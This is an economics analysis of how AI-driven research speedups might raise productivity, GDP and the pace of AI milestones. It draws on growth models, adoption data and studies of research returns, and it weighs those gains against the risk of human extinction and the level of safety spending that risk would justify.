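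The research speedup would matter more if the invention spread faster. If it took 10 years to spread, doubling research speed would cut the total time by a quarter, from 20 years to 15.

There is some evidence that diffusion is speeding up. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries had adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and had adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. But they measured when a technology arrived in a country, and widespread use can come much later. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

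The example of a single invention also understates the value of faster research, because laboratories keep inventing. A laboratory that finishes an invention every 10 years will have three in full use after 55 years. At double speed it will have six, as long as later inventions are no harder to find. Slow diffusion delays the use of the extra inventions but does not reduce their number.

Doubling research speed yields economy-wide gains of 8 per cent after ten years and 21 per cent after fifty if companies use new ideas immediately. If each idea instead spreads evenly over 25 years, the gains fall to 1.7 per cent after ten years and 18 per cent after fifty. The speed of diffusion therefore matters much more for a ten-year forecast than for a fifty-year one.

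### Inventions that improve inventing

Steam engines and electric motors mainly helped people produce goods. A research speedup is more like a new way of making inventions. The classic example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described in 1957 as "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had found a way to breed superior corn for any particular region, rather than one superior plant that would grow everywhere, so they had to repeat the work for each region.

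Iowa farmers increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years. Alabama farmers started much later, largely because seed companies developed hybrids for the best markets first. Part of what looked like slow adoption was a wait for more research, and faster research would shorten that kind of delay. The 35-year example therefore separates research from diffusion too strictly.

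Hybrid corn is also a warning about the long run, because a better method of inventing did not prevent ideas from getting harder to find. Yields kept rising for decades, but Bloom and colleagues found that corn is among the areas where further progress has become harder most quickly.

Some methods of inventing may have had bigger effects. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution had lasting importance because it brought a new method of invention, even though growth at the time was slow. British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 0.75 per cent a year over the following four decades. Crafts suggests that AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution if it improves research in a similar way. However, the British case doesn't show how much of the acceleration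 came from better methods and how much from more inventors.

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern made the case for AI as a method of invention in 2018, before the current generation of models. They found in decades of scientific papers and patents that AI research shifted strongly from about 2009 towards systems that learn from data, and that much of the growth was in applications outside computer science. This is good evidence that the method is general, but it does not show how much faster researchers made discoveries. The best estimate of that speedup remains a multiplier of about 1.2 for science as a whole.

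### Research speedups beside the earlier technologies

The next table shows how much a lasting research speedup would add to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points. Like the figures for steam, electricity and computers, these include growth from the extra equipment that companies install as technology improves.

| Economy-wide research multiplier | Average over the first ten years, if companies use ideas immediately | Peak, after 25 years, if ideas spread evenly over 25 years |
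|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.94 |

With slow diffusion, a multiplier of 1.5 would add slightly less than steam did at its peak. A multiplier of 2 would add close to the lower estimate for electricity, and a multiplier of 3 would add close to the higher one. None of these would match the full contribution of computers in the late 1990s, but a multiplier of 3 would add about as much as that contribution grew from the early to the late 1990s. The multiplier of 1.2 that current evidence supports would add about a third as much as steam did.

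US TFP has grown by 0.9 per cent a year since 1987. If companies used new ideas immediately, a multiplier of 2 would raise that to about 1.4 per cent over the first ten years, the pace of 2000–07. A multiplier of 3 would raise it to about 1.8 per cent, close to the pace of the 1930s. Matching the whole post-war boom, which lasted 25 years, would take a multiplier of about 7, because the easier ideas would run out over that time. TFP rises by about a third less than output per worker here because it excludes the contribution of extra equipment.

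These comparisons understate AI's effect in one important way, by leaving out any gain from using it in offices, shops and factories. The figures for AI cover only faster research, while those for steam, electricity and computers cover their use in ordinary production.

Growth accounting also overstates the importance of the older technologies, because it measures what a technology contributed rather than what the economy would have lost without it. Without steam engines, many mill owners would have built more water wheels. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower. The figures for AI, by contrast, already compare the economy with one without AI.

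The delays may be an even less reliable guide than the sizes. Electrification required power stations, wiring and new factories, whereas researchers can use AI on computers they already own. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with the reorganisation itself, for example by rewriting a company's old software. On the other hand, three technologies are a very small sample, and economists chose them because they succeeded, leaving out technologies that failed to spread.

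## Estimating how soon faster AI progress reaches output

The comparison with steam and electricity left out AI's use in offices, shops and factories. Faster AI research matters there too, because it makes capable systems available sooner. If this puts the whole economy one year ahead in using AI, output rises by about AI's contribution to one year's growth. That is 0.5 per cent if AI adds half a percentage point a year, and 3 per cent if it adds three points.

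If AI capabilities arrive a year early but companies take as long as before to adopt them, the economy gets only 31 to 43 per cent of the full gain, based on the curves in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

### The task formula

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to estimate how much AI would add to TFP over ten years:

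TFP gain = share of tasks affected × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

The last term is there because the savings apply only to labour costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
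| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

(Acemoglu's lower figure of about 0.55 per cent makes a further allowance for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.)

The individual ratios are modest, but they multiply to a tenfold difference. On a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks affected explains 47 per cent of the gap, the share worth automating 33 per cent and the cost saving 17 per cent. Acemoglu took his figure of 23 per cent for the share worth automating from a study of computer vision, where many tasks needed a costly custom-built system. Companies can now rent a general-purpose model and use it for many tasks, which is a reason to use a higher figure.

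The cost saving matters more in Adhikari's (2026) comparison, in *AI Economics*, of Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data. Both estimates have AI affecting work that accounts for 18 to 20 per cent of wages. But Acemoglu's relies on laboratory experiments in which AI speeds up tasks by 1.2 to 1.6 times, whereas the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. AI therefore adds 0.06 percentage points a year to growth on Acemoglu's estimate and 0.7 to 1.2 points on the other.

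Usage data probably overstate the gain from AI on the average task, because people give AI the tasks it does well. Experiments can overstate it too, because they often train people to use the tool and then instruct them to use it, as *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out. Korinek and colleagues start from gains that are about a quarter of the size, measured in logarithms, of an estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

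### What a one-year lead adds

If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, output after ten years is about 5 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If the same process had started a year earlier, output would be about 5.5 per cent higher on that date. A one-year head start therefore raises output by about 0.5 per cent, and the gap stays that size for as long as AI keeps adding to growth at the same rate. If AI added 3 points a year, the gap would be about 3 per cent.

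This level effect is temporary, because the economy that started later catches up once AI stops adding to growth. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth for 30 years, starting a year earlier produces a total gain of about 15 per cent of one year's output, spread over those 30 years.

If companies adopted each new system immediately, an overall progress multiplier of 2 would double AI's contribution to growth, from 0.5 percentage points to 1, or from 3 to 6. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise the contribution by half.

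### Weak links

The task formula works best for small gains. When gains are large, the tasks that people still do limit output. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Charles Jones gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, although their users are not 100 million times as productive.

If a kind of work accounts for 1 per cent of the economy's costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, cutting the cost of that work by 27 per cent raises output by 0.3 per cent. Making it ten times cheaper raises output by 1.4 per cent, and making it free raises output by 2 per cent. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold cut in cost, and further progress on the same task adds little.

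Growth therefore depends on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their TFP growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but expects this to take decades.

Jones and Tonetti's model suggests another reason for delay. In the model, a company automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the gap is 3 points, a machine that costs the same as a person today will be 26 per cent cheaper after ten years, before counting any rise in wages. That is close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving. AI may improve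 much faster than past machines, which would shorten this delay.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a fuller version of the task formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, to describe three possible paths for the US economy. They do not say how likely each one is. The table shows the economy on each path at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
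| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP above its path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, the 57 per cent gain is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour's share of income is 60 per cent. The simple formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 per cent, close to the full model's result. GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, much more than TFP, because companies also build more equipment, such as data centres, which makes the capital stock 13.8 per cent larger. If capital were much harder to expand, GDP would rise by 6.4 per cent.

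Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects. Korinek works there, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June to work there too. However, readers can inspect the inputs and replace them with their own.

#### Why innovation adds so little

Faster discovery contributes very little in any of these scenarios. In 2030, the stock of ideas is 0.07 per cent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 0.20 per cent in the substantial one and 0.61 per cent in the extreme one. This is partly because the gains take time. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas eventually gains about 10 per cent, but most of that comes after 2030.

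The other reason is that the model fixes research spending as a share of GDP, so research input rises only as much as GDP does. In the substantial scenario, that is about 8 per cent by 2030, or a research multiplier of 1.08. The survey of scientists by Google and MIT already suggests a multiplier of about 1.2. The model also leaves out feedback from new ideas to further automation. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the effects on innovation are probably a lower bound.

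Any gains from AI improving itself are part of the model's assumed path for AI productivity. The scenarios therefore show what happens if capable AI arrives sooner, but not what a research speedup causes.

### Moving capabilities forward without adoption

The model has separate curves for what AI can do and how often people use it. The next table shows the simple formula's results for the start of 2030 when these curves move forward by one year. "Capabilities" covers both the share of tasks AI affects and the gain on each one.

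| Scenario | Extra TFP if capabilities are a year ahead | If adoption is a year ahead | If both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.23% |
| Substantial | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Extreme | 3.7% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

A year's lead in adoption is worth more than a year's lead in capabilities in every scenario, though only slightly more in the extreme one. Having both leads is worth more than the sum of their separate effects, because better AI is more valuable when more people use it.

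The same method gives the effect of a lasting speedup. Suppose that from mid-2026, AI capabilities advance m times as fast as in the substantial scenario.

| m | Lead by the start of 2030 | TFP gain with the scenario's adoption | TFP gain if adoption is equally far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.75 years | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 6.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 7 years | 8.8% | 21% |

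With adoption unchanged, doubling the pace of AI progress roughly doubles the output gain by 2030, and going from double to triple adds less. Making AI progress 1.5 times as fast adds 1.5 percentage points in three and a half years. Making all scientific research 1.2 times as fast would take about nine years to add as much. Over this decade, an AI research speedup would therefore probably raise output sooner by bringing automation forward than by speeding up science.

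These figures are rough because the simple formula overstates the largest gains, and the scenario's curves may already include some of AI companies' current speedup. If they do, applying the full multiplier counts that part twice.

### The argument over explosive growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, regard annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 per cent as extremely unlikely, even though they think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening.

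They recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent. In their baseline, AI adds about 2 to 3 percentage points a year to the usual 2 per cent growth. Although they are sceptical of explosive growth, their baseline implies that a one-year lead could be worth 2 or 3 per cent of output. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

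In theory, AI could make growth much faster. An economy normally gets diminishing returns when it adds machines without adding workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can expand their workforce by building more computers, then use the extra output to build still more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

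*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links investment in AI to automation and output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. With extra obstacles, such as workers being unable to move to other tasks, growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent.

Weak links do not explain the gap between GATE and the lower forecasts, because GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. The extreme scenario also has AI doing 30 per cent of all tasks, with growth of 15.4 per cent. The models produce broadly similar results for automation on this scale, with very fast growth.

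They differ mainly on how soon automation spreads through the whole economy. That spread is the first of five assumptions that Moll and Imas say explosive growth requires. In the final year before 2030, AI's share of all work rises from 3 to 4 per cent in the modest scenario, and AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. In the substantial scenario, the share rises from 7 to 12 per cent and AI adds 3.4 points. In the extreme scenario, the share rises from 17 to 30 per cent and AI adds 13.4 points. Double-digit growth therefore requires AI to take over roughly a tenth of the economy's work in a single year.

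GATE reaches that pace easily because it does not model how technologies spread or the robots that manual work would need. In the model, the world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. By default, GATE predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They conclude only that nobody should be highly confident either way, and note that GATE also omits some things that would speed up growth, such as ordinary TFP growth.

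Jones and Tonetti also disagree with one of their critics about timing. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent by 2040, while *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent.

Moll and Imas's other assumptions matter more once automation is widespread. One is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. If they spent the savings on land, live performances or care from another person instead, those would become the new weak links. Explosive growth also requires enough buyers and investment, no cyberattacks that destroy economic value, and very fast technological progress from automated research. A research speedup of 2 or 3 times helps with the last condition but does little for the others.

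For the rest of this decade, Moll and Imas have the better case. Korinek and colleagues use starting values that imply AI did about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work in mid-2026. Double-digit growth would require AI to take on about seven times that much every year.

### AI and US productivity so far

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that companies were adopting AI rapidly in 2026 but that most used it little or not at all. Its effect on national productivity appeared small, which fits their view that the recent improvement in productivity has older causes. The clearest effects so far were on investment and prices. Spending on data centres had risen sharply and pushed up the prices of components such as memory chips.

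Under the task formula, the effect should be small at this stage. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks affected by AI in mid-2026 at 14 per cent, with people using it for a tenth of the work on those tasks. With the substantial scenario's log gain of 0.35, TFP would be about 0.3 per cent higher than without AI (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35). Spread over two years or so, that would be very hard to detect in the national statistics.

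Weak productivity data in 2026 are poor evidence against large effects later, because all three scenarios start from the same values and barely diverge before 2028. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising.

A comparison of industries could show an effect before the national figures do. AI adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants, according to Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should pick up more in the first group. Other changes could also favour those industries, so the evidence would be stronger if the heaviest AI users within each industry also improved the most.

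### When the frontier matters and when adoption is the limit

In most of the economy, adoption currently limits productivity gains from AI more than capability does. If AI had stopped improving in mid-2026 but companies went on to use it for every instance of the tasks it already affects, TFP would rise to 2.9 per cent above its path without AI. That is nearly as much as in the substantial scenario, where AI keeps improving until 2030. If AI could suddenly help with all cognitive work but companies still used it only a tenth of the time, the gain would be 1.3 per cent.

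A faster frontier matters most for output in three situations:

- **Users switch quickly.** Software developers can start using a new model on the day it comes out, so they receive most of the benefit of an earlier release.
- **A missing ability blocks a whole job.** If an AI system handles nine steps of an insurance claim but often gets the tenth wrong, an employee may have to check the entire claim. A model that gets the tenth step right could save far more time than a tenth of the work.
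- **Better AI is easier to adopt.** A more capable system may need less training and supervision, or connect itself to a company's old software. In the substantial scenario, if a year's lead in capabilities also brought adoption forward by six months, the gain would be 1.4 per cent instead of 0.8.

Adoption still limits output where companies have useful AI systems but haven't reorganised around them, or where the law requires a person to approve the work. Construction and other manual trades often need capable robots rather than better language models. An AI company that doubles its research speed will have little effect on these parts of the economy until its systems help to design those robots or lead businesses to change how they work.

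## Putting a money value on the speedup

If AI permanently doubled the productivity of all research in the economy, the extra output would be worth about 4.6 years of GDP today, or roughly $390,000 per person in the United States. Doubling the productivity of only a fifth of research would be worth about one year of GDP. Companies that speed up research would keep only a small part of that value. Raising the risk of human extinction by about a percentage point could cancel the benefit to people alive today.

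### The return on ordinary research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the value of research by imagining that a country stops all of it for one year, then resumes the same projects. The United States would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so income would be 1.8 per cent lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the present value of that loss is 36 per cent of a year's GDP (1.8/5).

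benefit-to-cost ratio = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of output

= (1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% = 13.3

The average dollar of research therefore produces about $13 of benefits. Because the method uses only total spending and total output, it includes failed projects, copying between companies and sales that one company takes from another. The ratio of benefits to spending falls from 67 at a discount rate of 1 per cent to 9.5 at 7 per cent.

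Several corrections lower the baseline. The table applies each one separately.

| Correction | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| A third of the growth comes from extra equipment | $8.9 |
| All the extra equipment counts as a cost of innovation | $4.0 |
| Research causes only 40% of growth | $5.3 |

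The last row uses an estimate from Davidson's *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), which gives the rest of the credit to factors such as new businesses and learning on the job. Other corrections raise the return, because longer lives barely show up in GDP, official statistics probably understate the value of new products, and other countries benefit from American research. Jones and Summers find that these corrections can push the return above $20, and that it is hard to get the average below $4.

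### Why extra research earns less than the average

The next dollar may earn less than the average return of $13, because extra researchers duplicate some work and use up easy ideas that later researchers would have found anyway.

If research doubles for one year in an economy where knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year, knowledge ends the year 1 per cent above its old path. A permanent lead of that size would be worth 33 per cent of a year's GDP at a net discount rate of 3 per cent. With β at 3.1, however, the lead shrinks by about 3.1 per cent a year, which cuts its value to 16 per cent of a year's GDP (1/6.1).

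Jones and Summers also derive a formula for the marginal return. Without duplicated effort, it simplifies to:

marginal return = average return × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + growth of research effort)

They assume that research effort grows by 2 per cent a year, like the US labour force, which gives a marginal return of $9.5. Using the 4.3 per cent growth that Bloom and colleagues found instead lowers the return to $7.2, or to $6.4 if λ is 0.75.

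Combining the $7.2 figure with a delay of 6.5 years and Davidson's 40 per cent gives a return of about $2 per dollar spent on research, not counting health benefits or benefits to other countries. Extra research still looks worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

### The value of a lasting doubling

By the same approach, the value of a lasting research speedup is the sum of each year's gain from the productivity path worked out earlier, discounted to today. Because the gain is a percentage of a growing GDP, the right discount rate is the ordinary rate minus economic growth. With an ordinary rate of 5 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the net rate is 3 per cent.

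value = sum over all future years t of [(2 − e^(−0.031t))^(1/3.1) − 1] × e^(−0.03t) ≈ 4.6 years of GDP

| Years from now | Gain in output that year | Value today, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 13% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 21% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 24% | 1.2% |

Only 8 per cent of the total value comes in the first ten years, and 37 per cent comes after the first fifty, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate and on whether the speedup lasts.

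The next table shows the value of different research multipliers in years of GDP. A multiplier of 1.2 can represent either a doubling of speed in a fifth of research or the best current estimate of AI's effect on science as a whole.

| Net discount rate | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 11 | 20 | 34 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 14 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

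Lowering the net rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent more than quadruples the value of a doubling, which is a bigger change than raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 3 produces. People who agree on how AI affects research can therefore still disagree widely about what that effect is worth if they use different net rates.

Doubling a fifth of research is worth slightly more than a fifth as much as doubling all of it, because a smaller speedup uses up easy ideas more slowly. For very narrow speedups, the value is close to proportional to the share of research affected. Doubling 1 per cent of the economy's research would be worth about 5 per cent of a year's GDP.

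These figures assume that companies use new ideas immediately. If each idea spreads evenly over 25 years, a doubling is worth 3.2 years of GDP instead of 4.6. About a third of that gain comes from extra equipment that companies have to buy, and excluding that third reduces the value to 2.1 years. Any gain from using better AI in ordinary work would be additional.

### Who receives the value

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create as profit above the normal return on investment. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices and better products. Two per cent of the gains from a lasting doubling of all research would be about 9 per cent of one year's GDP. That is a very large sum, so innovators can have a strong incentive even though their share is small.

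Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured the gap differently. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some US companies than for others, to see how one company's research affected other companies. The research could help companies working on similar technology, which learned from it, and hurt companies selling similar products by taking their customers, an effect known as business stealing. A company whose slightly better product wins $1 billion of sales from a rival may earn a large return while adding little to the economy.

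Learning mattered more than business stealing. Research earned the company that paid for it about 21 per cent a year and society 55 per cent. Using data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) found in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to 4.

On these figures, companies receive roughly a quarter to a third of the return, far more than Nordhaus's 2 per cent, but the two measures are not directly comparable. Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return, as a share of the total gain. The company studies count the whole private return but include only the spillovers they can trace between companies, so they miss more distant benefits.

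Companies therefore normally invest too little in research. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that the best level of research spending would be two to four times what is actually spent. By the same reasoning, AI companies would invest too little in speeding up their research, since most of the benefit would go to their customers and other researchers.

This average may not apply to the leading AI companies. They sell similar products to the same customers, which makes business stealing more important. If one company releases a model six months before a rival would have released an equally good one, society gains six months' use of the model, but the company may win customers for years. This gives companies one reason to race. Secrecy also limits how much rivals can learn and makes them repeat each other's work.

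Even without considering safety, AI companies may therefore be investing either too much or too little in speed. They are more likely to invest too little in tools that help outside scientists and too much in work meant mainly to release a similar model slightly sooner.

(Counting benefits in dollars also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Davidson instead assumes that a 10 per cent rise in income does the same good at any income. Spending $1 on research then does as much good as giving $45 to people who earn $50,000 a year, but less than half as much as giving $1 to someone who lives on $500 a year.)

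### Growth against the risk of extinction

None of these values allows for the possibility that faster AI progress ends in catastrophe. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, people should keep using a dangerous AI as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth from AI

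Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption, because US estimates put it at about $250,000 and he uses annual consumption of about $40,000 per person. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, the break-even risk of death from AI is 10%/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. At a risk of 2 per cent, people should stop using AI immediately.

At 1 per cent they should continue, but not for ever, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, then in the model they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption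 is 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

A bounded research speedup offers much less than 10 per cent growth, so it justifies much less risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Someone with 40 years left would receive roughly half the value of a lasting doubling of research, or about 2.4 years of consumption. For that person, the doubling breaks even if it raises the risk of extinction by 1.3 percentage points (2.4/180).

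| Research multiplier | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 points |
| 1.5 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 2.4 points |

Only the *added* risk counts, since people would develop AI even without the speedup. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. If the true figure is 5 per cent, increasing that risk by about a quarter would cancel out the benefit to people alive today of a speedup that doubled all research. For a speedup that raised the economy-wide multiplier only to 1.2, an increase from 5 to 5.3 per cent would be enough.

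Better medicine could change this result. For an individual, a 1-point fall in the chance of dying from disease offsets a 1-point rise in the chance of dying in a catastrophe. In a second model, Jones considers accepting a one-time risk in exchange for 10 per cent growth. With the faster fall in the value of consumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, or 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far more than a moderate speedup is likely to deliver.

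The same figures can show how much to spend on safety. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to someone who values their life at $10 million. Jones's baseline assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Over 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

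AI companies would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, just as they keep only a small part of the benefits of research. They may therefore invest too little in both useful research and safety. A subsidy for all AI research would help with the first problem but could make the second worse. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Objections to pricing a catastrophe

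One objection is that extinction is worse than the sum of everyone's deaths because it also prevents all future lives. Jones acknowledges that his first paper treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. In the second paper, giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

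Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving full weight to all future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments could not accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The thresholds in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on the acceptable risk from a research speedup. Anyone who cares about future generations should usually accept less risk, unless the speedup also brings large and lasting gains in health.

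The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which nobody can measure precisely. This uncertainty matters a lot for Jones's 55-fold rise in consumption, but much less for a gain of 10 or 20 per cent. Such a gain is worth nearly the same under either of his assumptions, apart from their effect on the discount rate.

Another objection is that governments and companies could wait while researchers make AI safer, instead of either accepting the risk or giving up AI. Waiting would give up some of the benefits for a time, while extinction would end all of them permanently. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds a pause for safety work to Jones's model and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones also says it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the risk.

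The hardest problem is estimating the risk. Jones describes the yearly risks in his first paper as "completely made up". Forecasts can replace them, but forecasters disagree enormously. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) studies whether faster science is worthwhile if it also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Leaving extinction aside, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people a year. The forecasts Clancy used were well below that.

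Including extinction makes the answer depend on which forecasters are right. Subject experts in the tournament that supplied the forecasts gave estimates that implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the risk implied by generalists with strong forecasting records. With the experts' figures, one version of Clancy's model implies that we shouldn't speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare, while with the generalists' figures the future would have to be worth vastly more. This disagreement affects the answer far more than whether AI makes research 1.5 or 3 times as productive.

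## Converting the speedup into earlier dates

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, a milestone that was six years away arrives in three. If AI only doubles how fast researchers work, the milestone arrives in about five. Both estimates assume that the speedup stays constant and that computing power keeps growing as fast as before, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Dates under a constant multiplier

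If the overall multiplier stays constant at m, a milestone that would take D years at the baseline pace arrives after D/m calendar years. The table shows the result for a milestone six baseline years away. The last two columns use an overall multiplier calculated from the reported figure, with the same equal weights as before (σ and α both 0.5).

| Reported speedup | If it describes overall progress | If it describes software progress | If it describes labour uplift |
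|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 years | 4.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 3 years | 4.4 years |

At 1.7, the central estimate drawn from METR's findings, the wait is 3.5 years.

If a milestone is six years away at the baseline pace, doubling the pace brings it forward by three years, and tripling the pace adds only one more. More distant milestones move by more years. Doubling the pace brings a milestone one year away forward by six months, and one 20 years away forward by ten years. People who thought powerful AI was far off should therefore bring their forecasts forward by the most years.

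The distance to a milestone is usually harder to estimate than the speedup multiplier. If the milestone is 3 to 12 years away at the baseline pace, doubling the pace puts it 1.5 to 6 years away. That range is wider than the 2 to 4 years we get by fixing the distance at 6 years and varying the multiplier between 1.5 and 3.

A forecaster may also have already assumed some help from AI, so a published forecast can't be treated as a number of baseline years. If a forecast of six years assumed an average multiplier of 1.3, the milestone is 7.8 baseline years away, and a multiplier of 2 brings it to 3.9 years rather than 3.

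### Slower growth in computing power

If training compute stops growing at its old rate, the overall multiplier becomes:

overall multiplier = (1 − σ) × c + σ × software multiplier

Here c is the growth rate of training compute, in doublings per year, divided by its old rate. If compute growth halves (c = 0.5) while software improves 1.5 times as fast, the overall multiplier is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. The faster software only offsets the slower compute growth, so the milestone still takes six years.

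A halving of the growth rate of computing power is realistic. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so the rate has fallen from about 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3.

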